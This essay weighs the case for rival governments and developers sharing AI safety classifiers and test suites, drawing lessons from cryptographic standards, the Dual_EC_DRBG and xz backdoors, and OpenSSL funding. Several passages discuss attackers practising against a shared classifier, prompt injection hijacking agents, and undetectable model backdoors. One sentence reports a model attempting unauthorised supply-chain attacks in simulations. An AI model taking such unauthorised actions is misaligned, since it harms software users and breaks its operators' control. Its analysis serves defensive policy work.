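The case for openness in software depends on conditions that classifiers may not meet. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares what a disclosure gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if a good fix exists and can easily reach everyone. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because attackers could find the flaw themselves and a patch removes it completely, often within weeks, and installs automatically over the internet. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003,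 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

The steward can fix a bug in a test harness like any ordinary software flaw, and everyone can update. A blind spot in a classifier is more like the master key. Shevlane and Dafoe note that knowing how a detection system works can help someone avoid detection, and they expect openness to improve security less in AI than in computer security. Their conclusion is a reason for caution, but they argue from a theoretical framework and comparisons between fields, and do not measure how often disclosure has helped attackers.

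In their framework, publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A state with its own frontier developers could write a harness or train a classifier without help, so a published copy saves it some money. A small criminal group probably couldn't train a good classifier to practise against, but it can download one. Keeping a classifier from the Chinese government and keeping it from fraudsters are therefore separate aims, and export controls serve at most the first.

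### When every developer uses the same classifier

Suppose that five developers each run their own classifier, each classifier misses 5% of attacks, and the misses are independent, meaning that an attack's success at one developer tells us nothing about its chances at another. An attacker tries the same attack on all five. The chance of getting past at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23%

and the chance of getting past all five is

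0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about one in three million.

If the developers share one classifier that is equally good, an attack works against all of them or none, so the chance is 5% whether the attacker needs one success or five. Sharing therefore makes the attacker who needs only one less likely to succeed, and the attacker who needs five far more likely.

Whether a shared classifier is dangerous depends on the type of harm. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one developer's model to answer, and a shared classifier reduces the chance of that from 23% to 5%. An attacker might instead hide a command in a popular web page to hijack any AI agent that reads it. If the damage would be catastrophic only when every company's agents failed together, separate classifiers would be much safer.

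The attack gets past the same number of developers on average whether they use separate classifiers (5 × 0.05 = 0.25) or share one (a 5% chance of five failures, which is also 0.25). If each failure does the same amount of harm regardless of the others, sharing a classifier does not change the expected total harm. Sharing lowers it if the first failure does most of the harm, and raises it if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread out.

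Real classifiers are unlikely to fail independently. Developers train them on similar data with similar methods, so an attack that fools one is more likely than average to fool another. Suppose 3% of all attacks fool every classifier, and each classifier's remaining misses are independent.

| Arrangement | Attack gets past at least one | Attack gets past all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate classifiers, independent misses | 23% | About 0.00003% |
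| Five separate classifiers, partly common misses | 13% | 3% |
| One shared classifier | 5% | 5% |

Even this much overlap removes most of the protection that separate classifiers give against all of them failing together. But an attacker who needs only one success still does better against separate classifiers than against a shared one. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates both the benefits and the drawbacks of sharing.

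When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), and showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave the group worse off. Later work suggests that buying from different companies gives only limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that models distilled from the same larger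 model (trained to imitate it) can inherit weaknesses.

The calculation requires how often two systems fail on the same case, which differs slightly from how often they agree on a wrong answer. Tests of AI-written programs measure this more closely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is. None of these studies tested attacks on safety classifiers, whose failures could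 overlap more or less than these results suggest.

Estimates of monoculture also depend on how researchers define independence, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that they can nearly vanish when the analyst changes this baseline. For example, if some questions are hard for every model, we would expect models to fail on them together even if they had nothing else in common. The choice of baseline matters for explaining why models fail together, but it matters less for security, because an attack that gets past five classifiers does the same damage whatever the reason.

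The calculation also treats 5% as fixed for the classifier, but it is an average over some collection of attacks, and real attackers adapt. With a private copy to practise on, an attacker could try 60 variations, and if each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would get through with a probability of about 95%. If all five developers used that classifier, the same variation would work against all of them, so giving attackers open access to a classifier is more dangerous when every developer relies on it.

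Developers can share a classifier and also each run one of their own. An attack would then have to get past the shared classifier and at least one of the private ones. If all the misses were independent, the chance of that would be 0.05 × 0.23, or about 1%. Running two classifiers would take more computing time and block more harmless requests by mistake, and common weaknesses would again reduce the benefit.

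A shared failure may be harder to notice in a testing tool than in a classifier. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If every government institute used the same model as a judge, their inflated scores would agree, and the institutes might take this as confirmation.

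### Five questions to ask of each tool

The gains from sharing and the risks of sharing lead to five questions:

1. How much do the parties gain from using the same tool, compared with each having a good one of its own? Comparable test scores are a gain of this sort.
2. Would someone build the tool and keep it working without a shared arrangement? If so, joint ownership has to offer something besides money.
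3. What could an attacker or a rival do with a copy? The answer depends on whether the harmful part is separable, as test questions are from a harness, and on how quickly its users can replace it.
4. Can every party check that the tool does what its makers claim? A party that can't will want control over how the tool is made, or will refuse to rely on it.
5. What happens if the tool fails everywhere at once? A high cost favours keeping several versions, or adding private safeguards to a shared one.

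The answers may differ for a tool's code, content and records. They can also conflict, most often over disclosure and checking, because a party usually has to see a tool to check it. Open Skies handled that conflict by letting the observed country inspect the aircraft before it took off. A comparable inspection of a classifier would mean letting a rival examine the weights, the part its owner has most reason to hide.

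## How rivals came to trust common cryptographic standards

Governments that spy on one another encrypt much of their data with the same few algorithms, and so do competing companies. A cryptographic standard is a published specification of such an algorithm, precise enough that engineers who have never met can write programs that exchange encrypted messages. Many of the standards used worldwide come from one American agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known until 1988 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST consults the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and breaks foreign codes. Foreign users therefore have a lasting reason to distrust NIST's standards, much as a Chinese institute might distrust an AI test harness owned by the British government.

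NIST decides on changes to these standards, which rivals don't own jointly. Everyone else may implement them or ignore them. Standards from 1977, 2001 and 2006 show when distrustful parties accept this arrangement.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, but received no suitable submissions. After a second call, IBM submitted a design. The NSA evaluated it, and in 1977 the Bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outsiders objected to its short key and to a set of unexplained tables.

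The key had 56 bits, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), worked out what it would take to try every key:

2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys

A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every 56-bit key in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in about 20 hours, and on average would find the right one in half that time. Its estimated price was $20 million, within the budget of an intelligence agency but not of a thief. An internal NSA history, declassified decades later, records that the agency had pressed IBM for 48-bit keys and that 56 bits was a compromise. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could build a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

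The tables, called S-boxes, replace each group of six bits with four bits and make the cipher hard to solve with algebra. Neither IBM nor the NSA would say how IBM had chosen them, and critics feared that the tables hid a shortcut for breaking the cipher. A US Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had indirectly helped with the tables and had not tampered with the design, but outsiders had no way to confirm this.

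Evidence came in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference spreads through the cipher. DES resisted the technique well, but became much weaker when Biham and Shamir replaced its tables with random ones. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team knew of the technique by 1974 and built the tables to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed the technique to other countries.

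The critics were therefore right about the key, as they could show with arithmetic in 1977. They were wrong about the tables, but good evidence of that took another 13 years to appear. In the meantime, banks adopted DES. This was reasonable for a bank that feared thieves, but a foreign ministry that feared the NSA had much less reason to accept it.

### The competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard

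NIST chose the successor to DES in public. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, provided the winner's designers let everyone use their cipher free of charge. It also published its criteria in advance, ranking security first, then efficiency (mainly speed and memory use), then features such as simplicity and flexibility.

Fifteen designs qualified, and their designers had the skill and the motive to break one another's work. Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher, Magenta, at the first conference in 1998, and a group that included several competitors found a serious weakness in it there. The team behind another entry, Twofish, published the best attacks at the time on Rijndael, a cipher designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. With its shortest key, Rijndael scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attacks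 worked on versions with up to seven. Everyone could then see roughly how much safety margin remained, and the finding was more credible because it came from people who wanted Rijndael to lose.

In a non-binding poll at the last conference, in 2000, 86 participants favoured Rijndael and 10 opposed it, while IBM's entry had 13 supporters and 84 opponents. That October, NIST concluded in its *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000) that all five finalists offered adequate security, and it chose Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

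A US agency could adopt Rijndael, a Belgian cipher, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) because it didn't have to trust the designers. Daemen and Rijmen gave the formula for the cipher's S-box, the table it uses to substitute one byte for another. Anyone can reproduce the table by taking the reciprocal of each byte in a particular finite number system and applying a fixed transformation to the bits. Foreign users gained an extra assurance in 2003, when the US government approved AES for its own classified information, with the longer keys required for top secret material. If the NSA had known of a shortcut for breaking AES, this approval would have exposed American secrets to anyone else who found it.

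The AES competition showed that skilled people with a reason to break the cipher had failed, which was much better evidence of security than users had for DES, though not proof. To trust the result, rivals needed full information, a fair chance to object, and a steward whose reputation would have suffered if it ignored a good objection, but they did not need a vote.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption systems make keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict those numbers can reconstruct the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the other three.

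The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can add together. Multiplying a point by a number (adding it to itself that many times) is easy. Working backwards to find the number was, as far as the public knew, infeasible. The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*, without showing how the NSA had chosen them. In each round the generator holds a secret number *s* and computes

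output = *x*(*s*·*Q*)  
next secret number = *x*(*s*·*P*)

where *x* means the point's first coordinate. The generator also discards 16 bits of the output.

Suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d*·*Q*. That person sees one output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers the point *s*·*Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives

*d*·(*s*·*Q*) = *s*·(*d*·*Q*) = *s*·*P*

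which yields the next secret number and, from it, everything the generator will produce afterwards.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short talk in August 2007. In their experiments, 32 bytes of output was enough to identify the generator's internal state. They didn't accuse anyone of planting a backdoor, and they couldn't have proved it, because the constants look the same whether or not somebody knows *d*. Users therefore couldn't rule out a backdoor by reading the standard. The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving the points from a public source in a way anyone could repeat, much as Daemen and Rijmen had done with their table.

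NIST left the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, in place for six more years. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, citing documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness and had become the standard's sole editor. Within days NIST advised against using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST removed the generator from a draft of the standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

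Others could also exploit the constants by replacing them. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), found that someone had replaced Juniper's version of *Q* in 2012. Whoever did so could probably decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers. Because the mechanism was already there, they needed to change little besides that constant to take control of it.

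NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had gone wrong, and the committee consulted seven experts, including the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Bart Preneel. In its 2014 report, the committee found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST's revised procedures, published in 2016, commit it to principles such as transparency, balance among interests and worldwide acceptability.

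Joint control might not have stopped the generator. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which each national standards body has one vote, approved it in 2005, before NIST did. Some members voted for it without the time or expertise to question an NSA design.

### States that refuse the common standard

ISO members had become more careful by the time the NSA brought them its next designs. The NSA published two families of lightweight ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013, and wanted ISO to adopt them for small devices. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from several American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said he didn't trust the designers. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but ISO's cryptography group still rejected the rest in 2018. Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, who took part in the discussions, recount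 that the NSA was slow to explain its design choices and that its explanations didn't satisfy experts.

Nobody had broken the full Simon and Speck ciphers, but ISO members refused to standardize them because they expected the NSA to know more than they did, and after Dual_EC_DRBG they no longer gave it the benefit of the doubt. Their votes let them block a standard, which NIST's foreign users have never been able to do. But the veto covered only their own committee's standards, and a different ISO committee, responsible for radio tags, adopted both cipher families later the same year.

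China and Russia hedge by maintaining national algorithms. China has its own block cipher (SM4), hash function and signature scheme, and Russia has a family of standards named GOST. They use these alongside the international ones, since a Chinese browser still needs AES to reach many foreign websites. National algorithms raise the same suspicions abroad. Léo Perrin's *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019) showed that a table shared by two Russian standards has a strong hidden structure, although its designers had said they found it by random search. The paper didn't identify an attack, and the structure has no agreed explanation.

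### Post-quantum standards and the warning of December 2026

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which computers mostly use to agree on keys and sign messages over the internet. NIST opened another worldwide competition in 2016 to find replacements, and published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. Public attacks again eliminated many of the candidates, sometimes very late. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke the finalist Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. The same year, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, though its basic idea had survived 11 years of scrutiny. NIST's main choices rely on the mathematics of lattices, so in 2025 it picked a backup for key exchange that uses different mathematics.

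NIST expected an orderly changeover and set out the transition from the older algorithms in its October 2026 report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030.

Five weeks later, on December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a separate statement with two other agencies, the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the move, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

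Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on December 5. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The public doesn't know which algorithms are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues, including the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda's inference that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, complains that NIST has said little and that the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept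 them secret to exploit them.

As with the DES tables, the NSA is keeping its reasons secret, so users must judge its advice without them. But the public has had years to try to break the algorithms the NSA now recommends, so a foreign company can follow the advice without trusting the agency about anything else. NIST (2026) says it has assessed the research Anthropic reported and remains confident in those algorithms. It is probably referring to Anthropic's separate work on lattices, published on November 30, which outside cryptographers also judged to be no threat to cryptography in use.

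However, the new algorithms have had years of scrutiny rather than decades. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because they are all relatively young. One precaution is a hybrid, which combines an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic reports that NIST's October document confirms a route to certification for hybrid key exchange. The NSA also wants systems to be able to change algorithms later (cryptographic agility), and warns that this is hardest for keys and checks built into hardware.

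The American response could weaken the process that made the standards trustworthy. Anthropic and OpenAI write that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report citing two unnamed sources, says that both companies and Google have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work. Secrecy may well be right for a few months while companies replace vulnerable systems. As a permanent rule, it would put foreign users back in the position of DES's critics, who couldn't tell what the NSA knew.

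### What carries over to AI safety tools

A cipher is unusually easy for rivals to share because it is small, stays fixed for decades, and has an exact mathematical specification. Classifiers and test suites are harder to share because they are large, change often, and have to be validated by experiment.

| | Cipher | Classifier | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival has to inspect | About 50 pages for AES | Up to billions of weights, and the training data | The harness and perhaps thousands of questions |
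| How long a version lasts | AES has not changed since 2001 | Until attackers adapt or the policy changes | Until the questions leak or become too easy |
| What counts as a failure | An attack clearly faster than trying every key | More misses or false alarms than users will accept | Scores that misstate what a model can do |

A company can test whether its program implements AES correctly by encrypting published examples and comparing the results bit by bit. A classifier for harmful messages can't be checked this way, because two governments may disagree about whether it should block a given message. Even where they agree, the classifier will miss some attacks. One that misses 5% of them may still be worth running, although cryptographers would reject a cipher that exposed 5% of messages.

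A public competition would therefore work for only some AI safety infrastructure. Developers could attack one another's candidates for a shared classifier, and their rivalry would make the results more believable, as it did for Rijndael. But each published attack would also help criminals, and the winner would have to be tested again each time it was retrained. Holding a contest every few months would take far more work than the four years NIST spent on AES. The method is better suited to a harness or a format for signed statements, since these change slowly and don't depend on keeping their design secret.

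As with unexplained constants, whoever contributes a part that others can't fully inspect should show where it came from. The contributor of a test suite should say who wrote the questions and how the steward chose among them. The contributor of a classifier should document the training data and let the other parties watch or repeat the training, which is expensive and may expose trade secrets. Inspecting the finished model is a poor substitute. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who has the weights can't find it.

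NIST's failure over Dual_EC_DRBG is also relevant to choosing a steward. A foundation that managed a shared classifier but relied on one developer to explain it would be in the position NIST was in before 2013, even if its voting rules were fair. It would need staff who could find flaws themselves, and the independence to act when outsiders like Shumow or Ferguson found them first.

Countries would find it harder to keep the option of leaving a shared AI safety test than a shared cryptographic standard. China and Russia can keep their own ciphers because a computer can support several and use whichever one the other side accepts. Test scores are comparable only when everyone uses the same test, so countries that also want to be able to leave have to run some national tests alongside it from the start.

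## OpenSSL and the funding of shared security software

A cryptographic standard is a document, and somebody has to write and maintain the software that implements it. For much of the internet, that software is OpenSSL, a free library that volunteers started in December 1998. It implements TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, email and payments in transit. When a browser connects to a bank, it uses TLS to check the bank's certificate (a signed statement of who owns the site), agree on a secret key with the server, and encrypt everything that follows. Most companies don't write this code themselves, because mistakes in it are easy to make and hard to notice.

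In April 2014, Apache and nginx, the best-known web servers that use OpenSSL, together ran more than 66% of active websites, by Netcraft's count. Fewer sites depended on OpenSSL, since many didn't offer encrypted connections, but phones, firewalls and mail servers also used it. Anyone could use OpenSSL without paying, and theory predicts that such software will get too little maintenance.

### Heartbleed

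TLS has an optional feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still connected. It sends a short message and states the message's length, and the other computer sends the message back. On April 7, 2014, researchers disclosed that for two years OpenSSL had not been checking the stated length. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, worked like this:

1. An honest browser sends the word "ping" and gives its length as 4 bytes.
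2. The server stores the message in memory, copies 4 bytes starting from the "p", and returns "ping".
3. An attacker sends the same word but gives its length as 60,000 bytes.
4. The server copies 60,000 bytes starting from the "p". Only the first four are the attacker's word. Nearly all the rest is whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could include other users' passwords or the server's private key.

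Each request could return up to 64 kilobytes, as ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) explained, and an attacker could repeat it indefinitely. The repair took two lines of code, which Ericson (2025), in *State of the OpenSSL Community 3.6*, reproduces. The server now ignores any request for which

1 + 2 + stated length + 16 > actual size

A request needs 1 byte for the message's type, 2 for the payload's length, and at least 16 for padding, in addition to the payload itself. The legitimate request has a 4-byte payload, so it needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes, which is its actual size. The attacker's request is also 23 bytes long, but the payload length given in it would require 60,019 bytes.

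Netcraft found heartbeat enabled on 17.5% of encrypted sites, which together held about half a million certificates. Halderman, Bailey and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of popular sites had been exposed. Their range is wide because they began scanning two days after the disclosure, when many sites had already been patched.

After installing the patch, a site also had to replace its certificate and revoke the old one, because attackers could still use a stolen key. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) reports that weeks later, site owners had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable extended-validation certificates, which require a stricter identity check, and had not revoked 88%. Attackers used Heartbleed to steal keys from Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain, and took the records of 4.5 million patients.

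### One full-time developer

OpenSSL received $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who raised money for it through the OpenSSL Software Foundation. Newspapers reported this as its entire income, but the foundation also sold support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour, though its revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. A column in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that $2,000 buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's time. That greatly understates the work done on OpenSSL because it leaves out the contracts and the unpaid hours.

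Stephen Henson was the only team member with no other full-time job. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people. But he also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, so the project was short of qualified people as well as money.

Most of the money that came in paid for new features or government certification. US defence agencies had funded certification work for a decade, but Marquess thought that work did nothing for OpenSSL's overall quality. Very few customers paid to have the existing code reviewed and tidied.

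Donations from the public didn't fill the funding gap. Three days after the disclosure, the security researcher Kaminsky (2014) cited a press report of $841 in new donations. Marquess soon counted about $9,000 from roughly 200 donations, mostly of $5 or $10.

### The response to Heartbleed

Large companies that relied on OpenSSL pledged money within weeks. On April 24, 2014, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all, Ars Technica reported. Five more joined in May and brought the total to $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). One of the five was Huawei, a Chinese company, which was helping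 to pay for the same upkeep as its American competitors.

The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and funded the Open Crypto Audit Project to audit the code, according to the Linux Foundation (2014). A steering committee of member companies chose which projects to support. The donors therefore jointly controlled the fund but had no vote on OpenSSL's code. The Linux Foundation presented this as an advantage because it kept the projects independent.

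Other users made their own versions. Developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, copied OpenSSL that April and began deleting old code from their copy, LibreSSL. Google announced its own copy, BoringSSL, in June. Having separate copies provides some protection against one flaw affecting everyone. For example, BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) reports that a flaw disclosed in August 2026 doesn't affect BoringSSL, because the flaw entered OpenSSL after the split. Flaws from before 2014 could be in all three. Few organisations could afford to make their own version as Google did, and Google advises outsiders not to depend on BoringSSL.

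OpenSSL's own practices changed too. The team's June 2014 roadmap listed a lack of formal code review and a backlog of old bug reports among the project's problems. The project adopted its first bylaws in 2017. Henson left that October, when he was still its most prolific contributor "by a wide margin", according to OpenSSL's *Steve Henson* (2017). By then the project could absorb the loss. In October 2025, Ericson counted 19 committers, the people who may change the official code.

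The OpenSSL Foundation, which serves non-commercial users, and the OpenSSL Corporation, which serves commercial ones, have run OpenSSL as equals since 2024. Under the current bylaws, either can appoint a committer, but both must agree to dismiss one. Each organisation's members elect its board and vote on admitting new members, so no one gets a vote just by paying for OpenSSL.

The OpenSSL Foundation is funded by donations, and its *Our Supporters* reserves the top tier for those who commit $100,000 or more. The OpenSSL Corporation lists a new government certification as a 2025 milestone and funded the first OpenSSL conference. Ericson also lists a planned project with Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a public body, to work through a backlog of reported issues, which is the sort of work for which Marquess had few customers.

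In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative with a larger body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF says it had members in more than 40 countries by 2025. A related fund, Alpha-Omega, began in 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports that the fund had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million by March 2026.

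### xz, CVE and Let's Encrypt

Nobody funded XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it alone. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share the work. Collin explained that the project was an unpaid hobby and that his health limited what he could do. He gradually gave control to a helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan.

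In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Most Linux users had not yet received the new version.

A salary might have given Collin time to manage without Jia Tan's help or to check Jia Tan's work more closely. But Jia Tan contributed for more than two years and would easily have met OpenSSL's activity rule, which requires committers to write or review at least ten changes every six months to keep their access. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where reviewers would have looked. Requiring a second person to rebuild each release from the public code would have made the attack harder and taken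 little extra work. AI agents may attempt such supply-chain attacks too. In simulations that UK AISI described in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The CVE catalogue was well funded, but all of its money came from one source. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. The US government pays the nonprofit MITRE to run it, under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. On April 15, 2025, a letter leaked in which MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. The government extended it by 11 months at the last moment.

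Companies and governments around the world relied on the catalogue but had no say in whether it continued. Some members of its board announced an independent foundation to take it over, and the European Union opened its own database that May. Separate catalogues make each government less dependent on Washington, but if they number flaws differently, they lose the main benefit of a shared catalogue. The original has survived and is growing fast. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* forecasts about 100,000 new entries in 2026.

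Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, has had steadier support. Its sponsors include Google and Mozilla, which make competing browsers. Tens of thousands of individuals have also donated, according to its parent body, ISRG. In 2020 Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of roughly $3.35 million. It issued more than seven billion certificates in its first ten years.

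Let's Encrypt has many sponsors, so it is less vulnerable than CVE to one funder withdrawing. It is also easier to raise money for than OpenSSL, because its certificates last only a few months and websites would soon stop working if it closed. An unfunded library keeps running while its flaws accumulate, and its users may not notice until someone exploits one.

### Bugs that AI finds and people must fix

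Finding serious flaws in OpenSSL used to take scarce experts a long time, but the security company AISLE now finds them with an AI system. AISLE says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws assigned CVE numbers in 2025 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*). It also reported all 12 flaws fixed in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, as the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer confirmed. OpenSSL used AISLE's fixes for five of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*.

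Other projects received many worthless reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because so many were poor ones written by AI. The reports then improved, but there were far more of them. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. In May Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws to the Linux security list.

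AISLE reported one OpenSSL flaw 63 days before Anthropic independently reported it. Three parties reported another flaw within three weeks, according to an August advisory (OpenSSL, 2026). If several friendly researchers can find a flaw that quickly, an attacker probably can too, so maintainers have less time to repair it.

AI can help with repairs as well. In November 2026, *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that an OpenAI system had written 948 programs that take full control of a Linux machine, along with a patch for each flaw it used. The run cost $1.2 million, about $1,270 per exploit. Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL Software Foundation had never taken in $1.2 million in a year.

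Caswell (2026), OpenSSL's executive director, argues in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that a patch still needs someone who knows the project to check that it works and breaks nothing else. Sorting the reports before maintainers see them reduces the load. GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Projects that opt in can also get faster but rougher reports from Anthropic, which no person has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

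AI companies are also paying for some of the extra work their models create. In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon's cloud business gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. Since May, Alpha-Omega has paid for security engineers to work inside projects such as Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel, according to its *SEIRs*.

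Companies announced at least five separate schemes to secure open-source software within about two months that summer, Poireault found. One of them, Athena, is a coalition of two dozen companies that merges duplicate reports before they reach maintainers. It had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Athena also plans to build repaired versions of affected software before it discloses the flaws. Anyone who gets those versions early will be safer than the general public, so the coalition could turn part of a public good into a club good.

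### Was money the cure?

People often blame Heartbleed on a lack of money, and OpenSSL's history partly supports this explanation. One full-time developer could hardly write, review and repair half a million lines of code, and a larger paid team later coped when he left. But the project's funding, staff and rules all changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from its record how much each change helped.

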